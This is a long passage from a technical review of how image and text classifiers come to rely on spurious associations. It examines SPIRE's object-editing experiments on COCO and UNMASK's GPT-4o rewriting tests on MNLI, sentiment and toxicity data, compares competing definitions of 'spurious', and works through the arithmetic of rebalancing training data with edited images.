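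Reliance on an object can also be tested without edits. If the classifier relies on an object, its accuracy on unedited photographs should differ between those with the object and those without. Plumb and colleagues found that it generally does for the 29 pairs, in the direction the association predicts. They also compared three kinds of edit in their controlled experiments: hiding objects with grey boxes, pasting objects in, and in-painting, in which a network fills in the object's own pixels with plausible background. With all three, the classifier relied more on Spurious as the association grew stronger, so an artifact of grey boxes is unlikely to explain the trend.

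Filling an object with grey can also hide too little. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) filled in the bird with grey in 1,000 photographs, and a standard classifier still named the right class for 13.3% of them. Blurring the bird left 26.4% correct, and in-painting removed more of the evidence than either. A likely reason the classifier still got some of the grey-filled images right is that a fill that follows the bird's outline leaves a bird-shaped patch.

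SPIRE's rectangles leave no such outline, but they also cover whatever surrounds the object. A rectangle around a tennis player can hide part of the court, the net and perhaps the ball, all of which are evidence of a racket. Hiding them may account for some of the 63%. In-painting only the person's pixels would change less of the image, although the in-painting network may add something that wasn't there.

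Vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, avoid part of this problem. They cut an image into patches and process them as a set, so a tester can leave out the patches that show the person without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept its original answers even with large parts of the image missing. They also found that a ResNet handles missing regions better if it trains on images with missing squares, but the retrained network may rely on the candidate more or less than the one in use.

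### Screening features in text

UNMASK uses two steps to test whether a model relies on a feature. The first uses existing examples and takes less work than the second, which uses edited examples. The first step checks the model on texts that have the feature but not the label associated with it. For example, a negative word in the hypothesis is associated with contradiction, so the step uses pairs that have a negative word but are not contradictions. A model that relies on the word should misclassify many of these pairs as contradictions.

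Ravuru and Srivastava compare that rate with the rate for pairs without the feature, using a one-sided test for two proportions:

$$z = \frac{r_{\text{present}} - r_{\text{absent}}}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{present}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{absent}}}\right)}}$$

where $r$ is the rate in the two groups together. Suppose, for illustration, that a model says "contradiction" for 21 of 139 pairs with a negative word (15%) and for 69 of 861 without one (8%), where none of the pairs is a contradiction. Then $z$ is about 2.7, which luck alone would produce about three times in a thousand. The feature would pass, since the pipeline requires a p-value below 0.01.

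All ten MNLI features passed the screen on both BERT and RoBERTa, so the screen did not reduce the amount of editing. Passing is also weak evidence that a model uses a feature. Pairs with a negative word may be harder for other reasons, or closer in meaning to a contradiction, so a model could get more of them wrong even if it ignored the word. Comparing different photographs has the same weakness.

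### Rewriting a text without the feature

The second step starts from texts that have both the feature and its associated label, much as SPIRE starts from Both. GPT-4o rewrites each one to remove the feature while keeping the label correct. The predicate then checks that the feature is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without access to the old label, and the pipeline accepts the edit only if the two labels match. Otherwise GPT-4o tries again, up to three times, with feedback on what went wrong.

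In one example, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis contradicts this and ends with "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the end of the hypothesis to "this construction style is unknown", replaced "neither" and "nor" with "cannot", and deleted "all" twice from the premise. The new pair is still a contradiction.

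For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava measure how far the probability of the associated label moves:

$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j)$$

Measuring the shift in probability within each edited pair keeps the small changes in confidence that a flip rate discards. A paired t-test divides the average shift by its standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the shifts and $n$ is the number of edited pairs. The pipeline confirms that the model relies on the feature if the average probability falls by more than three percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

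The table shows the results, where a minus sign means a decrease. Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model three times and reached the same conclusions each time.

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT's average shift (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in common | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
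| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negative word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "every" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
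| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The pipeline confirmed nine of the ten features on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava present the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance. The conclusion is right, but this row is weak evidence for it. BERT's average shift for this feature, 7.4 points, is larger than for two features that passed. The feature failed because GPT-4o's accepted edits came from only 27 different pairs, which left a 95% interval running roughly from a fall of 17 points to a rise of two.

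Ravuru and Srivastava give the test a power of 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size about one time in three. They appear to have calculated this for a threshold of 0.05. At the pipeline's threshold of 0.01, the power would be nearer 0.15, and a reliable test would need around 120 pairs. They argue correctly that the small effect is consistent with a model that does not use the feature, but it is also consistent with one that does, so these 27 pairs support no conclusion stronger than "not confirmed".

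### What else the rewriting changes

An edited sentence looks more natural than a photograph with a grey box, but the editing can change the sentence's meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava had a graduate-level reviewer check 100 accepted edits, half of them from MNLI. The feature was gone in 98, and the label was still correct in 94. Five of the six edits with incorrect labels came from MNLI, typically because the rewriting had softened the original, such as by changing "never" to "rarely". All five were borderline cases that a more lenient reader would have accepted.

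Even a small share of softened contradictions can affect the result, because a perfect model should also become less sure that they are contradictions. If 10% of the edits soften the meaning, and each of those lowers the probability of "contradiction" by 30 points, the average falls by three points, which is the pipeline's minimum for an effect. Softening could therefore explain a fair part of the shifts of about eight points for the two negation features confirmed on both models.

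RoBERTa provides a control for the other negation features. Both models received the same edits, and for the three features confirmed only on BERT, RoBERTa's average shift was below three points. RoBERTa is the more accurate model on MNLI, so if the edits had changed the meaning much, its predictions should have shifted more. BERT's shifts of seven to ten points on those edits therefore probably reflect real reliance on the features. The pipeline also confirmed no features on two sentiment datasets, which suggests that rewriting alone doesn't produce large shifts.

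The word-overlap features are harder to defend, although they have the largest shifts. The predicate for the first row counts every word, including "the" and "is", so GPT-4o must replace most of the words the two sentences share. The rewrite will probably use rarer words and looser paraphrases, which alone might make the entailment harder for a model to recognise. An equally heavy rewrite that keeps the overlap would help as a placebo.

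Some edits remove too little. GPT-4o is instructed not to replace a listed word with a synonym, but the program checks only for listed words. The list of 21 negative words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the temple example passes the check even though its hypothesis is that temples "cannot" be pagodas. If BERT treats the two words alike, the test will understate how much BERT relies on negation.

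When several features occur in one text, GPT-4o removes them together, and the resulting shift counts towards each. The temple edit, for example, removed four features at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each shift as an upper bound on what the feature contributes by itself, which is reasonable as long as the features push the model in the same direction. Some features can't be separated even in principle. Any pair with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis also has a negative word in the hypothesis, so the rows for those two features partly measure the same thing, and the nine confirmed features are not all independent.

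On the toxicity dataset CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter version of the test that removes one feature and preserves the others. With joint removal, all ten features passed on both models. With single removal, interjections no longer passed on BERT (p = 0.068), although removing them together with other features had lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 points. The other nine still passed, so most of the findings there did not come from crediting a feature with the effects of others removed alongside it. The MNLI table uses joint removal, however, so its shifts are best read as the effects of whole edits.

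### Association without reliance, and the reverse

With these cautions, the tests confirm that a model doesn't necessarily rely on an association in its training data. Five of the 13 controlled pairs of objects in images already showed this. The clearest text example is RoBERTa, which didn't rely on the opposite absolutes despite their odds ratio of 8.05. BERT learned from the same data and reacted to the same edits, so the feature was learnable and the edits were strong enough to reveal reliance on it.

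The strength of an association still matters. For the other eight pairs, Plumb and colleagues changed only how often the two objects appeared together, and the flip rate generally rose as the association became stronger in either direction. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each model's training data had a different strength of association between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. When the researchers generated copies of the images with only the view changed, the share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no association to 47% with the strongest. On real images, all ten models had an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, between 0.72 and 0.84.

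The 11% flip rate presumably comes from imperfect edits and borderline cases, since using the view would not have helped that model. The same causes may explain much of the 10% average in COCO. A flip rate should therefore be compared with such a baseline rather than with zero.

Reliance also doesn't require an association. Birds and sheep have no association in COCO, yet they are among the 29 pairs. Their flip rate is uncertain, though, because by the same arithmetic as for ties and cats, they appear together in only about 30 training photographs. Toothbrushes and people are stronger evidence because they are equally unassociated but appear together in several hundred photographs.

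The classifier may still have learned the link from data. Plumb and colleagues started from a ResNet18 already trained on another large collection of photographs, and it could have learned the association there. Two objects can also be unassociated across a whole dataset but associated in part of it, such as the photographs of bathrooms. A count over all of COCO would miss both kinds of association.

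## Deciding whether an association is spurious

Hiding the airplanes in photographs of runways changed a classifier's answer about half of the time. The classifier evidently uses the airplanes, but the test doesn't show whether it should. An airplane might seem a fair clue, since airplanes land on runways. Someone has to decide whether the association is spurious before changing the training data, and researchers define "spurious" in ways that lead to different answers.

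### Rival definitions

Plumb and colleagues call a pattern spurious if it conflicts with domain knowledge (what people know about the subject) and does not generalise to other data. For the racket, they use a quicker rule: if the model's answer changes after an edit that leaves the racket in place, the model was relying on something other than the racket. This rule suits questions about whether an object is present, but it helps little with the sentiment of a review, because sentiment has no clear boundary that an edit could avoid.

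In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a spurious signal as an input feature that encodes the label but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the task's data. Their example is a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray when the task is to estimate the patient's age. The definition is easy to apply in their experiments because they planted the signals themselves, but they write that deciding whether a signal is spurious requires domain expertise in general.

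Ravuru and Srivastava use several definitions of a spurious association. Their formal definition covers any feature that changes the probability of a label, which would include every useful feature. In their prompt to GPT-4o, they ask for patterns that are not logically necessary for the classification. When they interpret their results, they ask whether the feature is logically independent of the label. These last two criteria differ. The word "excellent" isn't necessary for a positive review, because a reviewer can praise a film in other words, but it is hardly independent of whether the review is positive.

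The table applies three of these definitions to some hard cases. Several of the entries are open to argument.

| Feature and label | Conflicts with domain knowledge and fails on other data | No meaningful connection to how the data arises | Logically independent of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining table, fork | Depends on where the model will be used | No, people eat at tables | Yes |
| Airplane, runway | Depends on whether empty runways matter | No, airplanes land there | Yes |
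| Identity word, toxic comment | Partly, since abuse often names a group | No, for the same reason | Not always |
| "Excellent", positive review | No | No | No |

The association between forks and tables would probably hold in most collections of restaurant pictures, but not in images from a robot that unloads dishwashers. The same model could therefore need repair for use in the robot but not for use on restaurant pictures.

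Whether the association between runways and airplanes is spurious depends largely on what the label "runway" means. The labels came from captions, and people may well write "runway" because they see an airplane on the tarmac. A model meant to predict captions should therefore use the airplane, but a model meant to recognise runways, including empty ones, should not depend on it. Plumb and colleagues treated the association as spurious, and their repair greatly improved the classifier on data where airplanes no longer helped predict the label.

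Identity words show why generalisation can't be the only criterion. People do write abuse about religious and ethnic groups, so the association between these words and toxicity may well hold on a new website. The main objection to relying on it is that the model will flag harmless comments about those groups, which is unfair even if it reduces overall accuracy only slightly. But the model still has to take the words into account, because "I can't stand Muslims" is toxic and "I can't stand Mondays" isn't.

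### Whether a single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" can appear in a negative review, through negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader wouldn't go by that word alone. With two labels, their condition is

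$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every single feature } x_i$$

They model departures from this condition as the result of people discarding some examples. Suppose "amazing" starts out equally common in positive and negative reviews, and people discard a share $r$ of the negative ones that contain it. The proportion of the remaining "amazing" reviews that are positive is then

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

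If they discard half, the proportion is two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at two-thirds and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. At their threshold, a word that occurs 100 times fails if about 57% of its occurrences share a label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times fails at about 36%, close to the third expected by chance. Even "for" and "to" failed. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that an association is strong, and weaker evidence that it does harm. Models do learn some of these associations. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as input, the words most associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least associated words did. They acknowledge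 that one-word inputs are unnatural.

They also concede that using "amazing" is sensible for someone who only wants to classify film reviews. They object to treating the resulting accuracy as evidence that the model understands language. They also accept that some near-perfect associations are not artifacts. For example, in a grammar task about which word a phrase belongs to, a phrase starting with "of" almost never belongs to the verb "have", because of how English works. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a perfect correlation can still be spurious, so the strength of an association can't determine whether it is spurious.

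Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the example sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because the correct label is invariant to changes in that word alone.

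He uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can predict the sentiment of a review without affecting it, or the reverse. If 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, the food predicts the sentiment, but swapping one food for the other never changes the sentiment. Now suppose half of all praise takes the form "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while half of all criticism is "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in praise and criticism, so the word alone doesn't predict the sentiment, yet swapping it for "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment.

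In this grammar, Gardner and colleagues' condition holds for every word only if people negate half of their sentences. If they negated one in ten, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" would be positive, and there would be nothing wrong with the data. Eisenstein concludes that an association with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation, and that any meaningful definition requires domain knowledge. He defends the causal view on grounds of generalisation, because frequencies, such as how often people praise pizza, tend to change between collections, while the meanings of words mostly don't.

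Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on the context, such as negation. They draw the line partly with the probability of necessity,

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{x'} \neq y \mid X = x,\, Y = y)$$

This is the chance that an example with the feature $x$ and the label $y$ would have had a different label without the feature. It's close to zero for a comma and often high for "not". They argue that features like "not" are more common in language tasks. A good model has to take such words into account, but it shouldn't treat one as enough to determine the label.

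This seems right, and it changes how we should judge negation in MNLI. If the premise is "the man is asleep" and the hypothesis is "the man is not asleep", deleting "not" turns a contradiction into an entailment. So Ravuru and Srivastava are wrong to claim that negation is logically independent of the label. The rule that a negative word means contradiction, regardless of the rest of the pair, is spurious. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced pairs but not in text written under more natural conditions, which suggests that the rule reflects how the crowdworkers wrote their sentences. A repair should therefore remove the rule but leave the model sensitive to "not".

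### The sentiment control

Ravuru and Srivastava ran their whole pipeline on two sentiment datasets, where they expected the test of reliance to find nothing. IMDB contains long film reviews, and SST-2 contains short sentences averaging 19 tokens. On each, the pipeline selected ten features, nearly all of them lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent". The features had an average odds ratio of 5.14 on IMDB and 4.94 on SST-2, and an average precision above 80% on both.

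| | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Features selected | 10 | 10 |
| Features with enough texts to test | 5 | 8 |
| Features confirmed by the edits | 0 | 0 |
| Average shift in BERT's probability (points) | −0.26 | −0.67 |

None of the shifts was significant even at the 0.05 level. These figures come from one training run of one model, BERT.

The edits removed the listed words while keeping the sentiment the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls this an invariance test, because a good model's prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, such as replacing "excellent" with "terrible", and checks that the prediction reverses too. Ravuru and Srivastava's control includes only the invariance test. It shows that BERT can make the same prediction without these words when the rest of the text still expresses the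 sentiment, but it can't show that BERT doesn't use them when they are present.

Suppose BERT puts the odds of a positive review at 400 to 1, and the word "excellent" multiplies those odds by seven. Deleting the word would leave odds of about 57 to 1, so the probability would fall from 99.8% to 98.3%. That is half the three-point drop the pipeline requires, even though the word influenced the prediction. Replacing "excellent" with other praise would make the drop even smaller.

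Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the null result in two conflicting ways. They say in one passage that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, and in another that the model has learned to ignore these correlations. A further experiment counts against the second interpretation. When they used a method called LEACE to erase the directions linked to these features from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. They note that this erases far more than individual words, so it doesn't prove that BERT uses the words, but the drop is hard to explain if BERT ignores them.

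They also tried seven other repairs on the IMDB model, treating the sentiment words as spurious. None of the seven changed accuracy on IMDB by more than half a point, and results on other datasets were mixed. For example, retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy by about one point on SST-2 and lowered it by nearly four on a collection of tweets.

The toxicity results show that the edits can't separate words that express the label from words that merely accompany it. Insults such as "idiot" express toxicity in roughly the way "terrible" expresses a bad review, yet they had the largest effect of any feature on the CivilComments list. BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 67 points when the edits removed them, compared with 43 to 52 points for the features containing identity words. If the edited comments are still toxic, BERT depends too heavily on insults and misses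 abuse phrased in other ways. That is worth fixing, but it doesn't make insults a spurious clue. The control therefore supports using the pipeline to screen associations less strongly than Ravuru and Srivastava suggest.

### Who decides in practice

A person can judge SPIRE's ranked list for COCO quickly because it has only 29 pairs. They can consider what the model is for, which a statistic doesn't reflect, but they may be wrong about where it will be used. The list can also mislead them, because it attributes a flip rate to "dining table" even if the grey box that hid the table also hid the plates. Plumb and colleagues repaired all 29 pairs and didn't measure how often different readers would agree, so their experiments provide little evidence about how well people judge the pairs.

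Automatic filters try to remove features that define the label. UNMASK removes only features that cover more than 90% of a label's examples, and sentiment features can fall well short of that because people express the same opinion in many ways. The most widespread of the 20 sentiment features, a word list that includes "bad", "worst" and "terrible", covered only 48.7% of negative IMDB reviews, and no feature on SST-2 covered more than 3.1% of its label, so the filter let them through. WASP's filter removes phrases that refer to the class itself, but it may leave in phrases for a defining part, such as a fire truck's ladder.

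UNMASK's other judge is GPT-4o, which proposed "terrible" for sentiment and "stupid" for toxicity. It may have followed its prompt too literally, since neither word is strictly necessary. The opposite mistake is harder to spot, because a feature that GPT-4o wrongly classes as essential never gets onto the list. It would be sensible to let the language model propose features and have a person remove the ones that belong to the task, which would take minutes with ten features to read.

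### When to leave an association alone

Even a clearly spurious association may not be worth removing if the data won't change. In the racket example, 99% of rackets are next to a person, so a repair that found 20 percentage points more of the rackets in Just Main would raise the share of all rackets found by only 0.2 points. A loss of slightly more than 0.2 points on Both would cancel that gain. But this calculation assumes that every missed racket matters equally, so it would be a poor reason to neglect a small group of people whose harmless comments a filter keeps blocking.

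Removal can also reduce accuracy in ways that are harder to predict. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analyse linear models with more parameters than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. A small example of this kind shows what can go wrong. Suppose the right answer is always $2z_1 + 2z_2$, but $z_2$ is zero in every training example, so the model can't learn its effect. A spurious feature $s$ happens to equal $z_1 + z_2$. If training picks the smallest weights that fit, the model with access to $s$ will predict

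$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + z_2$$

whereas the model without it will predict only $2z_1$. Removing $s$ therefore doubles the error on new examples, from $z_2$ to $2z_2$, and groups with large values of $z_2$ suffer most. If $s$ had equalled $z_1 - z_2$, removing it would have reduced the error from $3z_2$ to $2z_2$.

Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when every label appears equally often with every spurious feature, and can make a model more vulnerable to other spurious features. Their experiments on toxic comments and CelebA found the same effects in non-linear models. In their remedy, robust self-training, one model uses the feature when labeling extra data, and a second model learns from those labels without the feature. In the example above, the second model could learn to predict $2z_1 + z_2$ without $s$ as an input. Their warning applies most directly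 to deleting a feature. Adding training examples that weaken an association is a milder step, though it can also have drawbacks.

When one of Ravuru and Srivastava's repair methods used their own feature list instead of a list of insults, the toxicity classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identity groups but less accurate on toxic ones for every group.

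## Rebalancing the training data with edited images

Once someone has judged an association spurious, the next step is to remove it from the training data. SPIRE keeps all the original photographs and adds edited ones until, for example, rackets are equally common in images with and without people. It then retrains the classifier on the enlarged set.

### The balanced distribution

Plumb and colleagues aim for what they call the balanced distribution. It keeps the share of photographs that contain Main, and it puts Spurious in half of the photographs with Main and half of those without:

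$$P(\text{Spurious} \mid \text{Main}) = P(\text{Spurious} \mid \text{not Main}) = 0.5$$

About 3% of COCO's photographs contain a racket, so the balanced distribution has 1.5% of photographs in Both, 1.5% in Just Main, and 48.5% in each of the other two splits. Relying on people to detect rackets neither helps nor hurts the model on this distribution. Shifting the distribution further, so that people became a sign that there is no racket, would penalize that reliance directly but would also teach the model a new false rule.

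Any shared value would make the two objects independent, but 0.5 also gives Both and Just Main equal importance. Using the natural rate of Spurious instead would make little difference for rackets, since people appear in 54% of all photographs. For forks, COCO has about three photographs in Both for every one in Just Main, and using the natural rate of dining tables, 10%, would change the ratio to one in Both for every nine in Just Main. Performance on forks would then depend mostly on forks without tables, which is a drastic change to make without knowing where the model will be used.

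SPIRE is also meant to keep the marks of editing from predicting the label. Suppose someone took photographs from Both, covered the people with grey boxes, and added the results to the training data. Every photograph with a grey box would contain a racket, so the model could learn to associate boxes with rackets. Plumb and colleagues therefore try to have Main in half of the photographs with any given mark, whether a grey box or an object pasted in an odd place. Pasted objects often look odd because SPIRE copies an object's pixels from one photograph into the same position in another, whatever the scene.

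### When half of the photographs contain Main

When Main and Spurious each appear in half of the photographs, as in Plumb and colleagues' controlled experiments, the single number $p = P(\text{Main} \mid \text{Spurious})$ describes the association between them. Both and Neither each make up $p/2$ of the data, while Just Main and Just Spurious each make up $(1-p)/2$.

If $p$ is above 0.5, SPIRE makes four kinds of edited copy. It hides Spurious or Main in photographs from Both, and it pastes Main or Spurious into photographs from Neither. Each kind uses a share $q$ of the photographs in its starting split. Just Main and Just Spurious each receive two of the four kinds, so they catch up with the larger splits when

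$$\frac{1-p}{2} + 2q\,\frac{p}{2} = \frac{p}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = \frac{2p-1}{2p}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and 200 photographs, $q$ is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and each kind of edit copies 40 of the 90 photographs in its starting split.

| Split | Original | Copied from Both | Copied from Neither | Total with SPIRE | Total with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | – | – | 90 | 90 |
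| Just Main | 10 | 40, Spurious hidden | 40, Main pasted in | 90 | 55 |
| Just Spurious | 10 | 40, Main hidden | 40, Spurious pasted in | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | – | – | 90 | 110 |

Main appears in half of the 80 photographs with a hidden object and in half of the 80 with a pasted object, so SPIRE meets both of its aims here.

The last column follows the earlier method of Shetty and colleagues, as Plumb and colleagues apply it to a single pair of objects, which removes one randomly chosen object from each photograph. The 90 photographs in Both produce 45 copies for Just Main and 45 for Just Spurious, and the 20 photographs that contain only one of the objects produce 20 copies for Neither. This weakens the association but does not remove it. Main is in 62% of photographs with Spurious and 33% of those without, compared with 90% and 10% originally. The odds ratio falls from 81 to about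 3.3, whereas SPIRE brings it to 1.

To compare the two rules fairly, Plumb and colleagues reran the random removal with grey boxes instead of Shetty and colleagues' in-painting. SPIRE's rule gave higher accuracy on balanced data and a smaller difference in accuracy between Both and Just Main. Random removal narrowed the difference between Neither and Just Spurious somewhat more, but usually lowered overall accuracy too much. One likely reason is that most of the photographs it adds lack Main (65 of the 110 in this example), which pushes the classifier towards predicting "no".

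Random removal does have an advantage that this comparison leaves out. It needs no list of spurious associations, because it removes any of COCO's 80 types of object and so weakens many associations a little at a time. Shetty and colleagues also tried a version that changes the training objective. For each object $i$ in a photograph, it adds the penalty

$$\max\left[0,\; S_i(x^{-i}) - \min_{j \neq i} S_i(x^{-j})\right]$$

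where $S_i$ is the classifier's score for object $i$ and $x^{-j}$ is the photograph with object $j$ removed. The penalty applies whenever the classifier fails their removal test by scoring an object higher in the copy that lacks it. Such failures fell from 34% of cases to 25%, whereas adding the randomly edited photographs alone brought them down only to 32%. But the penalty targets exactly the quantity that the test measures, so some of that improvement was to be expected.

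### When one object is a sign that the other is absent

If $p$ is below 0.5, the association is negative, and the Both and Neither splits need more photographs. The share to copy for each kind of edit is $(0.5-p)/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.1$, the original splits are 10, 90, 90 and 10, and SPIRE again makes four sets of 40 copies, which brings each split to 90 photographs.

The marks of editing are a problem this time, because the model can use them to label all 160 edited photographs correctly without learning to recognise Main. Moving a photograph from Just Main to Both requires pasting in Spurious, and moving one from Just Spurious to Both requires pasting in Main, so all 80 photographs with a pasted object contain Main. Moving a photograph from either split to Neither requires hiding an object, so none of the 80 photographs with a grey box contains Main.

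Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, but their repair still raised accuracy on balanced data when $p$ was 0.2 or lower. One possible fix is to add decoys, such as photographs from Both with a grey box over empty background and photographs from Neither with an unrelated object pasted in. However, matching the number of existing edited photographs would take 80 decoys of each kind, so about 62% of the training set (320 of 520 photographs) would be edited.

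Random removal does worse on the original problem here, because removing objects cannot add a photograph to Both. It produces splits of 10, 95, 95 and 190. Main is still in only about 10% of the photographs with Spurious, compared with 33% of those without it.

### When Main is rare

Most objects appear in only a few percent of COCO's photographs, which makes the exact balanced distribution a poor target for training. For example, suppose Main is a dog and Spurious is a sheep. At the published rates, about 880 of every 100,000 photographs have a sheep and no dog, and about 95,000 have neither. Making half of the photographs without a dog contain a sheep would require adding about 94,000 edited photographs to Just Spurious, more than 100 times the number of originals there. Almost all of the edited photographs would then lack Main, so the marks of editing would become a sign that Main is absent.

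Plumb and colleagues therefore settle for making the two objects independent. For a positive association, SPIRE takes photographs from Both and makes $\delta$ copies with Spurious hidden and $\delta$ copies with Main hidden. It chooses the smallest positive $\delta$ for which Main is equally common with and without Spurious:

$$\frac{|\text{Both}|}{|\text{Both}| + |\text{Just Spurious}| + \delta} = \frac{|\text{Just Main}| + \delta}{|\text{Just Main}| + |\text{Neither}| + \delta}$$

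On the rounded rates for rackets and people, 100,000 photographs divide into 2,970 in Both, 30 in Just Main, 51,030 in Just Spurious and 45,970 in Neither. Multiplying out the fractions gives

$$2970\,(46000 + \delta) = (30 + \delta)(54000 + \delta)$$

$$\delta^2 + 51060\,\delta - 135{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

and the positive solution is about 2,520. So SPIRE adds 2,520 photographs of rackets with the people hidden and 2,520 of people with the rackets hidden. A racket then appears in 5.3% of the photographs with people and 5.3% of those without, where the original figures were 5.5% and 0.07%.

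This takes only 5,040 edited photographs, but they aren't spread evenly. Just Main, the group of photographs with a racket but no person, grows from 30 to 2,550, so nearly 99% of it contains a grey box. The model therefore learns about rackets without people almost entirely from edited photographs of tennis matches, with very few examples of rackets in a cupboard or a shop.

The rule can also produce a training set far from the balanced distribution. For forks and tables, the same calculation gives a $\delta$ of about 10,500, but Both contains only about 2,300 photographs, so SPIRE would have to use each one four or five times for each kind of edit. In the resulting training set, only 17% of the photographs with a fork also show a table, which is closer to the natural rate of 10% than to 50%. Forks without tables outnumber forks with tables by about five to one. Plumb and colleagues chose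 0.5 to avoid this sort of reversal. They still use 0.5 in their evaluation, so they test the model on a different distribution from the one it trained on.

For a negative association, SPIRE pastes Spurious into $\delta$ photographs from Just Main and $\delta$ from Neither, so that

$$\frac{|\text{Both}| + \delta}{|\text{Both}| + |\text{Just Spurious}| + 2\delta} = \frac{|\text{Just Main}|}{|\text{Just Main}| + |\text{Neither}|}$$

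With ties as Main and cats as Spurious, $\delta$ is about 100 per 100,000 photographs. Half of the pasted cats are in photographs with a tie, so pasting doesn't reveal the label, unlike with $p = 0.1$. This rule works only because ties are rare. Main is in half of the pasted photographs, so adding them can move the rate of Main among photographs with Spurious towards 50% but not past it. That is enough to reach the 3% target here, but not the 90% target with $p = 0.1$.

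### When editing cannot change the label

For scene labels such as runway and street, SPIRE can change only whether Spurious is present, because hiding the airplanes in a photograph of a runway does not turn it into a street. SPIRE makes one edited copy of every photograph, hiding Spurious where it is present and pasting it in where it is absent. Each copy keeps the original's label. Counting originals and copies together, exactly half of the photographs with each label then contain Spurious, whatever the original rates were.

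But the marks of editing then become associated with the classes. SPIRE puts a grey box wherever there was an airplane, so if airplanes were a sign of a runway before, grey boxes are now. Plumb and colleagues trained on 1,134 runway photographs and 12,543 street photographs. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the runway photographs and 1% of the street photographs had airplanes. About 88% of the photographs with a grey box would then be of runways, and about 98% of the photographs with a pasted airplane would be of streets. A classifier could learn both patterns and still treat an airplane in an ordinary photograph as a sign of a runway.

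Rebalancing worked much better in practice than this arithmetic suggests, and performance on unedited photographs improved greatly. The arithmetic shows only that a model could fit the training data with a bad solution. Whether it learns that solution depends on how easily it can detect the edits and on which of its layers are trained.

### What the marks of editing can still give away

Even when grey boxes alone don't predict the label, a grey box and a person together can. Half of the 5,040 edited photographs for the racket contain a racket, as intended, but these are exactly the ones without a person. A model could therefore treat a person as a sign of a racket when there is no box, and as a sign of no racket when there is a box. It would label all of the edited photographs correctly and still rely on people in ordinary ones. The size of the box may also be a clue, since people usually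 take up more of a photograph than rackets do.

Choosing the edits more cleverly doesn't avoid this. If the originals stay in the training set, the association among them is unchanged, so the added photographs must carry the opposite association to cancel it. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, make the argument formally for images produced by a generative model. If $Y$ is the label, $B$ the spurious feature and $G$ the source of an image (real or synthetic), then however someone augments the data,

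$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y)$$

The proof assumes that the most common value of $B$ differs between two of the classes. The racket example doesn't satisfy this condition, because most images with rackets contain people, and so do most images without them. The simpler argument about the original images still applies.

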